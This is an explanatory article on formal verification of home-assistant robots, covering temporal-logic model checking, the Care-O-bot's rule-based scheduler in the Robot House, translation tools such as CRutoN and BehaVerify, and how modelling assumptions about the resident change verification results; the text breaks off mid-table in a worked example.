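# Formal verification of home-assistant robots: safety, reliability and trust

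## Home robots, their decision software and the idea of a proof

A home-assistant robot is a machine that moves about a house and does practical tasks for the people who live there, such as fetching a drink, answering the door or reminding someone to take a tablet. Most of those people are not engineers, and some are old or ill. Software decides what the robot does next, and formal verification checks that software mathematically. An engineer states a requirement exactly, for instance that the robot never lowers its tray while something is standing on it. The engineer then describes the software and its surroundings as a mathematical model, and checks whether any sequence of events in the model could break the requirement.

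Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed research on robots that make their own decisions in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, and concluded that testing and simulation alone are not enough for these machines. A test shows what happened on one occasion, and a house can produce more combinations of events than anyone could stage. For example, the doorbell might ring while the robot is carrying tea, or the resident might change an order halfway through. A proof covers every combination of events in the model, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

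### Home robots in late 2026

The home robots that people buy in large numbers still only clean floors. Robot vacuum shipments in 2025 were in the tens of millions, compared with roughly 7,000 humanoid robots at work in industry and professional services (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). Robots with arms are still in pilots or offered through deposits and pre-orders. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, charges selected applicants $30 an hour for cleaning by humanoids, but a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI (ABC News, 2026, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*). The service was still a pilot on December 3 (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). 1X is selling a $20,000 humanoid, NEO, with deliveries due in 2026. Hart expects it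 to arrive with limited autonomy and remote supervision for unfamiliar tasks. Voxel, a two-legged rival at the same projected price, will not reach American homes before 2028 (*Media Monitor*, 2026). The Nori A3, which learns tasks from its owner, costs much less, at $1,688 (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*).

Figure, an American robot maker, has published results on how well a humanoid robot does chores in unfamiliar homes without a human operator. In September 2026 the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in a robot to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels. The robot had practised all three tasks elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in these homes. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for a partly finished job,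 and failed if a person had to step in for safety. It completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). It succeeded most often at making beds (67%) and least often at tidying toys (40%).

### The layers of a robot's software

Much of the research on verifying home robots concerns an older, slower robot in a single house. The University of Hertfordshire's Robot House is a furnished three-bedroom house in a suburb near Hatfield, north of London, where researchers run experiments with robots and volunteers. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) describes the house and one of its robots, the Care-O-bot 3. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA built this robot as a kind of butler, with one arm and a three-fingered gripper, a tray, a torso that bends,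 stereo cameras, coloured lights and a synthetic voice.

Motor control and navigation form the lowest layer of the robot's software. Given a destination, the navigation software uses laser range-finders to locate the robot, updates its map, plans a path and steers around obstacles. Another program translates commands such as "raise tray" or "move to location x" into instructions for the motors. The decision layer sits above these programs and chooses which command to give and when.

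In the Robot House, more than 50 sensors supply information to the decision layer. They register an open refrigerator door or cupboard drawer, a flushing toilet, and the weight of someone in a chair. Their readings go into a database table, along with entries that don't come from sensors, such as the robot's record of whether its tray is up. This table is the decision layer's only source of information about the house. If it lists the tray as empty when a cup is on it, the cup can fall even though the software works exactly as designed.

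Engineers build decision layers in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal for proof. The Care-O-bot uses stored rules. Its database holds 31 default behaviours, each with a guard (the conditions that must hold before it may run) and a list of actions. An engineer can read the behaviours one by one, and a program can translate them into a model.

A decision layer can also be an agent in the technical sense, meaning software that explicitly records its beliefs (the information it treats as true) and its goals (what it aims to achieve), and chooses a plan based on both. For example, a robot might have the beliefs that the kettle has boiled and that the resident is in the garden, and the goal of letting the resident know about the kettle. It would then choose to go to the garden door. Because the beliefs and goals are recorded explicitly, an engineer can check the reasons for a decision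 as well as the decision itself.

Figure's robot instead makes its decisions with a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training has adjusted until camera images and other inputs lead to useful movements. Nobody wrote a guard for picking up a toy, so there is none to read, and the boundary between deciding and moving largely disappears. With Tau's robots, a person at a desk does much of the deciding, and no one can prove anything about what that person will do.

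The Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project, funded by a British public research council, produced proofs about the Care-O-bot. *Can you trust your robotic assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) describes the project's plan to study this question using three methods. Computer scientists at Liverpool did the formal verification. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran simulated robots through large numbers of automatically generated situations and measured how much of the robot's possible behaviour the tests had covered. Researchers at Hertfordshire put people in the Robot House with real robots and asked whether they found the robots safe and trustworthy.

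### Model checking, by hand

The Liverpool group mainly used model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a model. Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* gives the standard definition of such a model. It has a set of states, each a snapshot of the system at one moment; a relation that fixes which states may follow which; and a label on each state listing what is true there. A run is an endless path through the states from a starting point. The checker tests whether a property, which is a requirement written as a logical formula, holds on every run. If the property fails on some run, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

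A hypothetical home robot tells the resident when the kettle has boiled and answers the door. Its model has four states, starts in Idle, and is small enough to check on paper.

| State | What is true | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | nothing of interest | nothing changes (Idle), or the kettle boils (Boiled) |
| Boiled | *boiled* | the robot starts its reminder (Reminding), or the doorbell rings first (Door) |
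| Door | *boiled*, *at door* | the robot finishes at the door (Boiled) |
| Reminding | *boiled*, *reminding* | the resident makes the tea (Idle) |

The states Idle and Boiled each have two outgoing transitions, and the model assigns them no probabilities. This is called nondeterminism, and it means the checker must follow both branches, however unlikely one may seem.

Engineers write requirements about such a model in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". "Always *A*", written G *A*, is true at a given moment if *A* holds then and at every later moment of the run. "Eventually *A*", written F *A*, is true if *A* holds then or at some later moment. "Next *A*", written X *A*, is true if *A* holds in the following state. "*A* until *B*" requires *B* to hold eventually and *A* to hold at every moment before it does. A weaker form, "*A*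 unless *B*", is also true if *B* never holds, provided that *A* holds for ever.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For the kettle robot, a bad event would be to announce boiling water when there is none:

G ¬(*reminding* ∧ ¬*boiled*)

In words, the robot is never reminding unless the kettle has boiled. The check starts at Idle and collects every state that a run can reach, which here means all four. The robot is reminding only in the state Reminding, where *boiled* is also true. No reachable state breaks the property, so no run does. Checking these four states proves the property for infinitely many runs of unlimited length, which no amount of testing could do.

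A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The natural one here is that a boiled kettle always leads to a reminder:

G (*boiled* → F *reminding*)

From Boiled the robot may go straight to Reminding, and then all is well. But it may also go to the door, and from the door it returns to Boiled, where the bell can ring again. That gives a counterexample:

Idle → Boiled → Door → Boiled → Door → …

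The kettle has boiled by the second state and the reminder never comes. The counterexample has to be infinite, because after any finite part of it the reminder could still come. A checker therefore reports it as an initial sequence of states followed by a loop. A violation of a safety property is easier to show, because the run can stop when the bad thing happens.

No visitor rings a doorbell for ever, so an engineer could add a fairness assumption, which excludes runs where the bell rings every time the robot returns. The property then holds, but the robot is unchanged and the proof depends on how visitors behave. A better repair is to change the robot so that it goes directly from the door to the reminder. Every run of the new model that reaches Boiled then reaches Reminding within two steps, whatever the visitors do, and the safety property still holds because no label has changed. The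 designer might never have thought of this repair without seeing the unrealistic run.

The repaired robot could still act too late, and checking the formula would not reveal this because "eventually" sets no deadline. The property holds even if the reminder comes after an hour-long conversation on the doorstep, when the water is already cold. Timed versions of temporal logic add time limits to the operators, such as "within five time units".

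Real models quickly become too large to check by hand. Fifty sensors that are each either on or off have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a million billion, without counting the states of the robot or the resident. Engineers therefore leave out whatever they judge irrelevant and use a program to search the remaining states. Webster and colleagues used SPIN, a model checker publicly available since 1991 that other engineers had already applied to flood barriers, telephone switches and space missions.

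### Safety, reliability and trust

In everyday use, a safe robot is one that does not hurt people. Dixon similarly defines safety as showing that the robot does nothing that unnecessarily endangers the person. In logic, a safety property is a requirement that something never happen, whether or not it would be dangerous. The kettle robot's safety property rules out a false announcement, which would injure nobody. A medicine reminder that never comes breaks a liveness property, yet it could put someone in hospital. An engineer who confused the two meanings and proved only safety properties in the logical sense would miss some of the worst harms a home robot can cause by failing to act.

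Reliability is how consistently a robot does what it should over a period of use, usually expressed as a rate. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. A proof of safety does not provide such a rate, and a safe robot can still be unreliable. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station hurts no one but is useless. A good rate does not establish safety either, because a single wrong movement in 10,000 could tip hot tea over somebody.

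Liveness properties seem closer to reliability, but a proof about the decision layer assumes that the layers beneath it work. An engineer might prove that a robot always eventually gives the command to tidy the toys. If its arms and hands succeeded as often as those in Figure's trial, the toys would still be on the floor after six out of ten attempts.

A robot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on. This includes safety and reliability, and arguably other matters, such as who can look through its cameras. Dixon also includes whether people perceive the robot as safe, useful and reliable, but it is clearer to treat that separately as trust, meaning how far people actually rely on the robot. A resident may trust a robot too little or too much. One who has seen it drop a cup may ignore its medicine reminders, even though an engineer has proved that they always come when they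 should. Another may be so charmed by its polite voice that they let it carry boiling water, though nobody has checked that it can do so safely. Formulas about the robot's handling of a kettle or a tray don't cover what the resident thinks of it, which can only be found out by studying people who live with one.

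## Turning a robot's rules into a model a computer can check

The kettle robot was easy to model because it existed only on paper. A model of the Care-O-bot has to be based on the rules in its database, which control a physical robot in a real house. If someone misreads a rule while converting it, the checker will prove properties of a model that doesn't match the actual robot.

### The fridge alert, row by row

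One of the Care-O-bot's 31 default behaviours tells the resident that the fridge door is open. *The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) prints the behaviour's database rows. Two rows form the guard and nine list the actions. In *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, Gainer generated a model for the model checker NuSMV. The right-hand column below shows what each row became in that model.

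| Row | On the Care-O-bot | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | The fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds | The door is open in this state and was open in the one before |
| Guard | *alerted* is false | *alerted* is false |
| Action 1 | Turn the light yellow | *light* becomes yellow |
| Action 2 | Drive to the living room and wait for the drive to finish | *location* becomes living room |
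| Action 3 | Turn the light white and wait | *light* becomes white |
| Action 4 | Say that the fridge door is open | *says* takes the value for that sentence |
| Actions 5–7 | Cancel any pending trips to the charger, the table and the sofa | Three goals become false, one per step |
| Action 8 | Offer two buttons: go to the kitchen, or wait here | Either choice may follow |
| Action 9 | Set *alerted* to true | *alerted* becomes true |

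On the robot, each condition in a guard is a query that returns a row from the table of sensor readings only if the condition is true. The yellow light warns people that the robot is moving, and the white light means it has stopped. The last action makes the guard false, so the robot doesn't repeat the trip straight away. A separate behaviour sets *alerted* back to false after five minutes, and if the door is still open the robot makes the trip again.

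### How the robot chooses

Every behaviour has a fixed priority between 0 and 90, and the robot carries out one behaviour at a time. When it is free, it starts the highest-priority behaviour whose guards hold. The fridge alert (60) takes precedence over a trip to the kitchen (40) and an offer to watch television together (30), but not over answering the doorbell (70). If several behaviours share a priority, the robot loads them in a random order and runs whichever comes first.

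A flag on each behaviour shows whether the robot can interrupt it. The trip to the kitchen is interruptible, so the robot abandons it as soon as the guard of a higher-priority behaviour becomes true. The fridge alert is not interruptible, so it runs to the end once it starts. Gainer's copy of the rules has another flag for behaviours that the scheduler cannot pick, such as lowering the tray, which run only when another behaviour calls them.

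Although this is simple, the behaviours can combine badly. The behaviour that notices the doorbell has priority 80, but its guard only checks whether the bell rang in the last ten seconds. Suppose a visitor rings just as the robot sets off for the living room to report the fridge. The robot must finish that alert first, and if this takes more than ten seconds, it will never announce the visitor. Reading either behaviour alone would not reveal this fault, which is a good reason to put all 31 into one model.

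### Through Brahms to SPIN

The Liverpool group's first approach used Brahms, a language for simulating people and robots that work together. NASA had used it to model teams of astronauts and robots exploring planets. Webster and colleagues rewrote each Care-O-bot rule as an IF–THEN statement and then as a Brahms "workframe", which pairs a condition with a list of actions. Most rules became one workframe each. Rules that have the robot ask the resident a question on a tablet generally needed more than one, because the resident's answer is a separate event.

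A program called BrahmsToPromela then translated the Brahms model into PROMELA, the input language of the SPIN model checker. The translator follows a precise mathematical meaning that researchers had already given Brahms, so this automatic step is better justified than the manual one. Webster and colleagues chose this route because the translator already existed and the workframes closely resembled the robot's rules.

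Translating through Brahms made the models larger than they needed to be. Agents in Brahms can hold beliefs about what other agents believe, so the translator stores each belief as an array with an entry for every agent and object in the simulation. SPIN also accepts at most 255 symbolic names of a certain kind, and a model that included several days of a resident's logged activities exceeded the limit. More seriously, as Dixon and colleagues point out, the first Brahms model left out priorities and interruptions, so it could not have shown a doorbell delaying a fridge alert.

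### By hand to NuSMV

Dixon and colleagues instead wrote a NuSMV model directly from the rules. Some of its variables copy the robot's true-or-false flags, such as *alerted*. Others, such as the robot's location or the colour of its light, can take one of a few values. A variable called *schedule* holds the behaviour the robot has just selected, and two more record which behaviour is running and how far it has got.

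The scheduler becomes a list of cases, each pairing a guard with a behaviour. NuSMV goes down the list and takes the first case whose guard holds, so the high-priority behaviours come first. The sensor readings for the television, the fridge door and the doorbell may change at any moment.

This model had 130,593 reachable states, compared with at least 652,573 in the first Brahms version, even though it added priorities and interruptions. NuSMV checked each property in 6 to 13 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 for the Brahms route. But Dixon and colleagues concede that translating by hand is slow and prone to error. The Hertfordshire team also kept adding and removing behaviours, and each change would have required more work on the model.

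### CRutoN, an automatic translator

Gainer, then an undergraduate at Liverpool, wrote a program called CRutoN to do the translation automatically. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later presented it at a conference on formal methods (*CRutoN*, 2017). The program reads a text file of rules exported from the database, along with two files that describe how to interpret them. One gives the grammar of each kind of sentence, for example "Time is between … and …". The other identifies which words name a variable and which give its value. When Hertfordshire invents a new kind of rule, a user can add a line to each of these two files without changing the program.

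CRutoN first produces an intermediate form that lists the variables and then the behaviours, each with its priority, flags, guard and actions, but without the English sentences. A second step turns this form into NuSMV input. Gainer kept the two steps separate so that other researchers could later write translations for other model checkers.

The database text contains spelling mistakes, such as "AnserDoorBell", so CRutoN compares names and merges those that are nearly alike. Otherwise, two spellings of one flag would become two variables, and one behaviour might set a flag that no other behaviour reads.

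Gainer tested the program on the rules that Dixon and colleagues had translated by hand. The user had to help it only once, with a behaviour that had no guard. NuSMV then gave the same results for the same seven properties as it had for the handmade model.

Whether the generated model was smaller than the handmade one depended on how CRutoN treated time. Measured by the number of possible combinations of values, the generated model was about an eighth the size of the handmade one under the default settings, and about twice its size under a setting that keeps short time conditions. In the model that Gainer prints, one state stands for 600 seconds. At that scale, the default setting ignores any condition shorter than 300 seconds, and the rules contain four of these: two of 10 seconds for the doorbell, one of 30 for the fridge and one of 60 for a medicine reminder. The other setting gives each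 of them a counter with two values. Together, the four counters multiply the number of combinations by 2⁴, or 16, which accounts for the difference in size between the two settings.

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does with the Robot House's sensors. The larger generated model has 19 true-or-false variables, which alone allow 524,288 combinations. Including its locations, sentences, steps and counters brings the total to about 12 million billion, even though the robot mostly just drives to a room and says something. NuSMV can handle this because it represents whole sets of states as compact diagrams and because a run can reach only a small share of the combinations. Both generated models still had more reachable states than the handmade one. When the resident presses a button, CRutoN's models update the robot's flags one after another,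 whereas the handmade model updates them all in one step.

Seven matching verdicts are encouraging, but they don't show that the two models are equivalent. In the rule file that Gainer prints, the five o'clock medicine reminder has a flag that stops the scheduler from picking it, and no other behaviour calls it. The robot asks whether the resident has taken the medicine only if a second flag is set, and only this reminder sets that flag, so the robot in the generated model never mentions medicine. Somebody may have switched the reminder off on purpose, perhaps for an experiment. But none of the seven properties concerns medicine, so the matching verdicts could not have revealed that the reminder was off.

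### What the models leave out

An abstraction is a deliberate simplification of the model, and the most drastic example is simplifying the timing. Dixon and colleagues removed delays and time limits of 60 seconds or less, including the fridge alert's 30 seconds. For the rule that the robot may offer to watch television only after an hour, they used a variable with five values (0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes). Five-minute steps would have been more accurate but needed 13 values.

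In Gainer's model, each state represents ten minutes when the model is timing a condition, but each robot action also takes one state. The fridge alert has nine actions, so at ten minutes per state, the modelled robot takes an hour and a half to report an open door.

This often makes no difference for a property without a deadline, since a condition that takes an hour to become true still becomes true eventually. It matters when the order of events depends on real durations, as with the unanswered doorbell. Suppose an engineer tried to repair that fault by making the guard check the last five minutes instead of the last ten seconds. Gainer's model rounds both periods to a single earlier state, and the handmade model omits the ten seconds, so the engineer could not use either model to decide whether five minutes is long enough.

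CRutoN's models also leave out physical movement. An action either happens completely or not at all, and driving to the living room just changes the value of *location*. The modelled robot can't get stuck behind a chair, so a proof that it reaches the living room shows only that it is commanded to go there.

CRutoN also discards the words "and wait for completion", which appear in many rules. Webster and colleagues explain that on the real robot these waits stop actions from overlapping, so that the light doesn't turn white while the robot is still moving. If a programmer forgot the wait after the drive to the living room, the Care-O-bot could roll towards somebody while its light signalled that it had stopped. The correct rule and the faulty one produce the same model, so checking properties of that model could not reveal the missing wait.

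Some abstractions are safer than others. A model that lets the doorbell ring at any moment includes runs that no real house would produce. The checker may then raise a false alarm, but a property that holds on all the model's runs also holds on the realistic ones among them. If the model leaves out an event that can happen in a real house, the checker can miss a failure that involves that event.

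The tray in Gainer's model is an example of the more dangerous kind. One requirement is that the robot never lowers its tray with something on it. CRutoN classed "the tray is empty" as one of the robot's internal flags, which change only when a behaviour changes them. In the printed model this flag starts as true and no behaviour ever makes it false, so NuSMV would confirm the requirement simply because the modelled tray is always empty. An analyst who noticed this could let the flag change freely, as the doorbell does, but the passing result alone would not prompt anyone to check.

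### Rules without an agreed meaning

All three routes require someone to know what the rules mean. A language has a formal semantics if a mathematical definition fixes what every statement in it does. Brahms has one, but the Care-O-bot's rules had neither a formal semantics nor a defined grammar. Gainer worked out what the rules meant by studying them and writing to the researchers at Hertfordshire, then recorded their meaning in an appendix.

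The rows are easy to misread. The first condition of the fridge alert is "Fridge Freezer Is \*ON\*", which doesn't mention a door. The doorbell condition is harder to interpret. It requires the bell's power reading to be above 1, followed by the words "AND was in this state within the last 10 seconds". This could mean that the bell has rung at some point in the past ten seconds, or that it is ringing now and was already ringing a moment ago. A quick press of the button satisfies the first reading but perhaps not the second. CRutoN's output follows the second reading, and its guard holds only if the bell registers in two successive states.

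Gainer made a larger mistake early on when he overlooked two fields in the database. The first records whether a condition combines with the next by "and" or "or", and the second records whether to negate the condition. For example, the guard for the television offer should hold if someone is sitting on any one of five sofa seats, and only the first field marks those five conditions as alternatives. Gainer had to rewrite part of the program when he found the fields.

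He also wrote nine general properties that any correct model should satisfy, for instance that only one behaviour runs at a time and that a non-interruptible behaviour completes all its actions. Checks like these catch programming errors in the translator but can't catch a misunderstanding of the robot, because he based both the properties and the translator on the same understanding.

Comparing two models has a similar weakness if both make the same simplification. The real robot loads behaviours of equal priority in random order. CRutoN gives them a fixed order by default, and so does the handmade model, because NuSMV reads a list of cases from the top. Both models could miss a fault that appears only in another order, and their results would still agree. CRutoN has an option that makes the checker try every choice among behaviours of equal priority, but this makes the model more complicated.

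The most direct remedy would be to set up the same sensor readings in the Robot House and in the model, and see whether the same behaviour starts. A few dozen cases chosen to cover ties, short rings and interruptions would test the interpretation of the rules much more thoroughly than checking seven properties on a second model.

### Newer translators for behaviour trees and ROS 2

Many robot builders now organise decisions as a behaviour tree, which the program visits from the top at regular moments called ticks. A branching point can be a "selector", which tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, or a "sequence", which runs them in order until one fails or is still running. The fridge alert would be a sequence that checks the door, checks *alerted*, drives and then speaks. The Care-O-bot's priorities would become the order of branches under a selector, with the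 doorbell ahead of the fridge.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a current translator from behaviour trees to nuXmv, a model checker that takes input in the same style as NuSMV. The choice of translation made a large difference in its experiments. A straightforward version treats every visit to a node as a separate step and stores the status of every leaf, which gave 2²²⁶ possible combinations for a tree with 263 nodes. BehaVerify's method treats a whole tick as one step and computes everything in between, which reduced the figure to 2¹⁰. The time to check one property fell from 53 seconds to 0.11.

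Serbinowska and colleagues say this reduction discards none of a tree's meaning, because they define that meaning tick by tick. It should therefore avoid the risk of hiding something that came with removing the seconds for the Care-O-bot. The two versions also gave the same verdict wherever the slower one finished. Serbinowska and colleagues are in a better position than Gainer because they have a definition to compare the translation with. However, the definition assumes that every node responds instantly and that nothing in the surroundings changes during a tick, which a slow robot in a busy kitchen could violate.

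BehaVerify also uses the file that produces the model to generate Python code that can run on a robot. With the Care-O-bot, the rules and the model were separate, and someone had to keep them consistent. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics (2025)* describes a tool that goes further, turning a behaviour tree into a formal model that engineers can check in advance and then execute directly on the robot.

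Other tools cover more of the robot's software. *AS2FM* (2025) presents a translator for systems built on ROS 2, a widely used framework in which separate programs control a robot by exchanging messages. The translator reads a behaviour tree in a popular software library's existing format and combines it with models of the other programs. Engineers still have to describe by hand what each leaf of the tree does, because the translator does not derive the result of a command such as "drive to the living room".

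The problem of meaning remains. Serbinowska and colleagues report that no two verification tools for behaviour trees share an input format or a definition of what the nodes do. In one common library, an ordinary sequence restarts from its first branch at every tick. Another also offers a sequence that resumes where it left off. The difference resembles the Care-O-bot's interruptible flag, because a tree that resumes in the middle may skip the checks that would have made it stop.

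Serbinowska and colleagues found this fault when they rebuilt a drone example published with another tool, BT2Fiacre. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical. But if the drone was already carrying out its low-battery manoeuvre, the tree resumed that manoeuvre, skipped the battery checks and never gave the order to land. BT2Fiacre could also have expressed the landing requirement, but the original specification included no battery requirement.

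## What the checks found, and how it depends on the assumed resident

The Liverpool group checked the Care-O-bot's rules first with Brahms and SPIN and then with NuSMV. The checks gave opposite answers to what looks like the same question, whether the robot will always eventually reach the kitchen if the resident sends it there. In the Brahms models it will, but in the NuSMV model it may never arrive. Both answers are correct for their models. They differ mainly because of the environment model, the part of a model that defines what the resident, the sensors and the house may do.

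### Four properties and four versions of the resident

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, checked four properties, and Webster and colleagues reused them in their longer study:

1. If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
2. If the resident tells the robot to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
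3. If someone has been on the sofa for at least an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked, it eventually comes to the sofa and asks whether the resident wants to watch television.
4. If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

The longer study adds the hour on the sofa. All four properties have the form G (*trigger* → F *response*), like the kettle robot's reminder, so they are liveness properties without a deadline. The formulas describe the robot's beliefs, but these match the facts because the study assumes that every sensor is accurate.

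The medicine property is weaker than the requirement behind it, that the robot should remind the resident, because its formula refers only to the robot's record that medicine is due. Webster and colleagues nevertheless later describe the result as showing that the robot will always give the reminder. In the rule file that Gainer prints, a separate behaviour sets the record to true at any time between midnight and 4:59 p.m., so it is normally true before five o'clock. The property would hold under those rules even though the scheduler can never pick the reminder.

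The robot's rules are deterministic, so all the branching in the Brahms models comes from the resident. In the simplest version, the day runs from noon to 9 p.m., and every hour the resident does one of six things: sits down to watch television, goes to the living room, goes to the kitchen, sends the robot to the living room, sends the robot to the kitchen, or does nothing. If the robot offers to watch television, the resident always accepts.

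Webster and colleagues thought this too simple, since real people also go to bed, go out and have visitors. They recorded one person living in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours, producing a log of 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity. Software inferred the activities from sensor readings. If there was pressure on the bed, it logged the person as in bed. If the bedroom lamp had also been off for five seconds, it logged them as asleep, even if they were lying awake in the dark.

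One model replays this log, accurate to the second. SPIN could not handle all of it, so the replay covers only the first 21 hours, from just after 11 p.m. until about 8 p.m. the next day. Another model lets the resident choose freely among 26 activities, 22 from the log and four from the original model.

The last model allows for people doing several things at once. At 5:25 one morning, for example, the person went into the bathroom and began using the toilet 15 seconds later, so the two activities overlapped. Webster and colleagues treated each combination of overlapping activities, such as sitting in the dining area while having a meal and taking medicine, as a separate activity. They found 133 such combinations in the log.

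| Assumed resident | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Six choices, one per hour | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
| Replay of 21 logged hours | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| 26 activities | 1,122,836 to 1,300,161 | 104 to 111 seconds |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4,248,201 to 4,587,998 | 848 to 872 seconds (just over 14 minutes) |

SPIN found no errors in any of the 16 checks. The largest check used about 6 of the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory, so there was not much room to model a more complicated resident.

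The replay has only one run, so it is closer to a simulation than to a proof about residents in general. Its best use is to test the model. An engineer could watch the real robot over the same 21 hours, and if it did anything the modelled robot did not, the model would be wrong. Webster and colleagues propose this comparison but report no results from it.

They also argue that the four models together give more assurance than any one of them. This is true only if the new versions of the resident create new kinds of difficulty for the robot. Most of the added activities, such as using the bathroom or running a tap, don't appear in any guard, so the robot behaves the same whether or not they happen. The roughly fourteenfold growth in the number of states is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the checks became to pass.

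The 133 combinations also reflect the habits of one person over a few days. Twenty-two activities have about four million possible combinations. Most are absurd, such as being in bed and on the sofa at once, but some ordinary ones must be missing from the 133 because they didn't happen that week. In the example Webster and colleagues print, a combination can happen only once, and only before 5 p.m.

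Another weakness is that properties in if-then form can be vacuously true. "If the resident gives an order, the robot eventually carries it out" is true of every robot, including a broken one, as long as nobody gives an order. An engineer can test for this by asking the checker to prove that no order is ever given. A counterexample shows that the model includes runs with an order, so the original proof is not vacuous. This check matters most for the replay, because a log of what household sensors detected may not include orders that the resident gave on a tablet. Webster and colleagues do not report such a check.

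### Seven properties when the sensors can change at any time

Dixon and colleagues left the person out of their NuSMV model. Its sensor readings can change freely, so the doorbell could ring at every moment of a run, as Dixon notes. Three of the seven properties held in this model and four failed.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the robot hasn't reported it, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then says so | Fails | A higher-priority behaviour, such as answering the doorbell, may run instead |
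| The same, provided that the scheduler has selected the fridge alert | Holds | Nothing can interrupt the alert |
| If the resident selects "go to kitchen", the robot eventually gets there | Fails | Higher-priority behaviours may run instead or interrupt the trip |
| The same, provided that the scheduler selects the trip at some point | Fails | Another behaviour may still interrupt the trip |
| If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and the robot hasn't had the goal of watching it for an hour, the robot eventually comes to the sofa and suggests watching together | Fails | Higher-priority behaviours may run instead or interrupt the offer |
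| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | Holds | Nothing can interrupt the raising of the tray |
| If the robot is on its way to the kitchen, isn't moving its tray, and the guard of the fridge alert becomes true, the trip stops in the next state | Holds | The alert has a higher priority and the trip is interruptible |

Dixon and colleagues predicted all seven verdicts from the rules, and the reasons in the table are theirs. They timed the checks with counterexamples switched off, and they do not print any failing runs. This is a pity, because some of the failures may be harmless. Suppose the robot is busy announcing a visitor and the resident shuts the fridge before it has finished. The robot then has nothing to report and rightly stays silent, but the run still breaks the first property, which applies as soon as the door is open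 for a single moment. A fairer requirement would accept either outcome:

G ((*door open* ∧ ¬*alerted*) → F (*robot reports it* ∨ ¬*door open*))

A counterexample to this version would at least involve a fridge that stays open.

The three properties that hold are not very informative about the robot as a household helper. They confirm that, in the model, a non-interruptible behaviour runs to the end and a higher-priority behaviour stops an interruptible one. Checking them is useful for finding mistakes in the model, but they are close to the definitions of the two settings. Dixon makes a similar criticism in the slides, saying that properties based on what people require of the robot would have been better.

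### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include the kitchen order and the television offer. Dixon and colleagues report that they could not prove any of the properties from the first Brahms study in their own model. Tracing a single kitchen order through each model shows why.

In the simplest Brahms model, a resident who sends the robot to the kitchen at two o'clock has made their one choice for that hour, so they can't also sit down and switch on the television. Webster and colleagues also assumed that the doorbell never rings. Dixon and colleagues explain that only one behaviour can be triggered at a time in this model, so no other behaviour competes with the trip. Nothing interrupts it either, so the robot reaches the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to a kitchen order at any other hour.

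In the NuSMV model, the order sets a flag that makes the guard of the kitchen trip true. If the doorbell rings at the same moment, its guard also holds, and the scheduler chooses the doorbell (priority 80) over the trip (priority 40). The bell may ring again after the robot has dealt with it, and a ring can also stop the robot on its way to the kitchen. In some runs the bell rings so often that the robot never reaches the kitchen, although the flag stays true throughout.

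Dixon and colleagues freed the sensors and added priorities and interruptions at the same time. Freeing the sensors probably mattered more. If only one guard can be true at a time, the scheduler never has to compare priorities and no other behaviour can interrupt, so adding priorities and interruptions to the first Brahms model would have changed nothing. An engineer could test this by running the NuSMV model with the doorbell and fridge sensors fixed, but neither study includes that experiment.

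This is also why modelling the resident's day in more detail did not reveal the problem. Webster and colleagues point out that in a real house the doorbell could ring or a visitor could come in, but the refinements they describe concern the resident's own activities. The priorities in their printed examples also differ from the robot's. The television offer and the lowering of the tray both have priority 10 in the Brahms model, but on the robot the offer has priority 30 and the lowering of the tray has priority 0.

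The NuSMV model has the opposite fault of allowing too much. One person can't sit on the sofa and open the fridge at the same time, but the sensors in the model can register both even if nobody else is in the house. Dixon suggests adding the person's location, so that the sofa sensor can change only when somebody is near the sofa. This would remove some unrealistic counterexamples, but it would also make the model larger and require a new assumption about visitors.

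Neither model captures everything about the scheduler. The group learned only later that behaviours of equal priority can interrupt each other. The trips to the kitchen and the sofa both have priority 40. If the resident has ordered both, each trip might in principle keep interrupting the other, and the robot could fail to complete either, even if the doorbell never rings.

### An order that disappears

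A doorbell that rings for ever is a far-fetched reason for the robot to miss the kitchen, but the rules also contain a more realistic way for it to fail, which neither study reports. The example below comes from reading the rule file that Gainer prints, not from a model checker or an experiment with the robot.

The robot is waiting in the kitchen, and its tablet shows an option to send it to the sofa. The resident has just taken milk from the fridge and left the door open.

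| Time | What happens | "Go to sofa" flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The resident opens the fridge | False |
| 20 seconds | The resident selects "go to sofa" | True |
| 21 seconds | The robot starts its trip to the sofa (priority 40, interruptible) | True |
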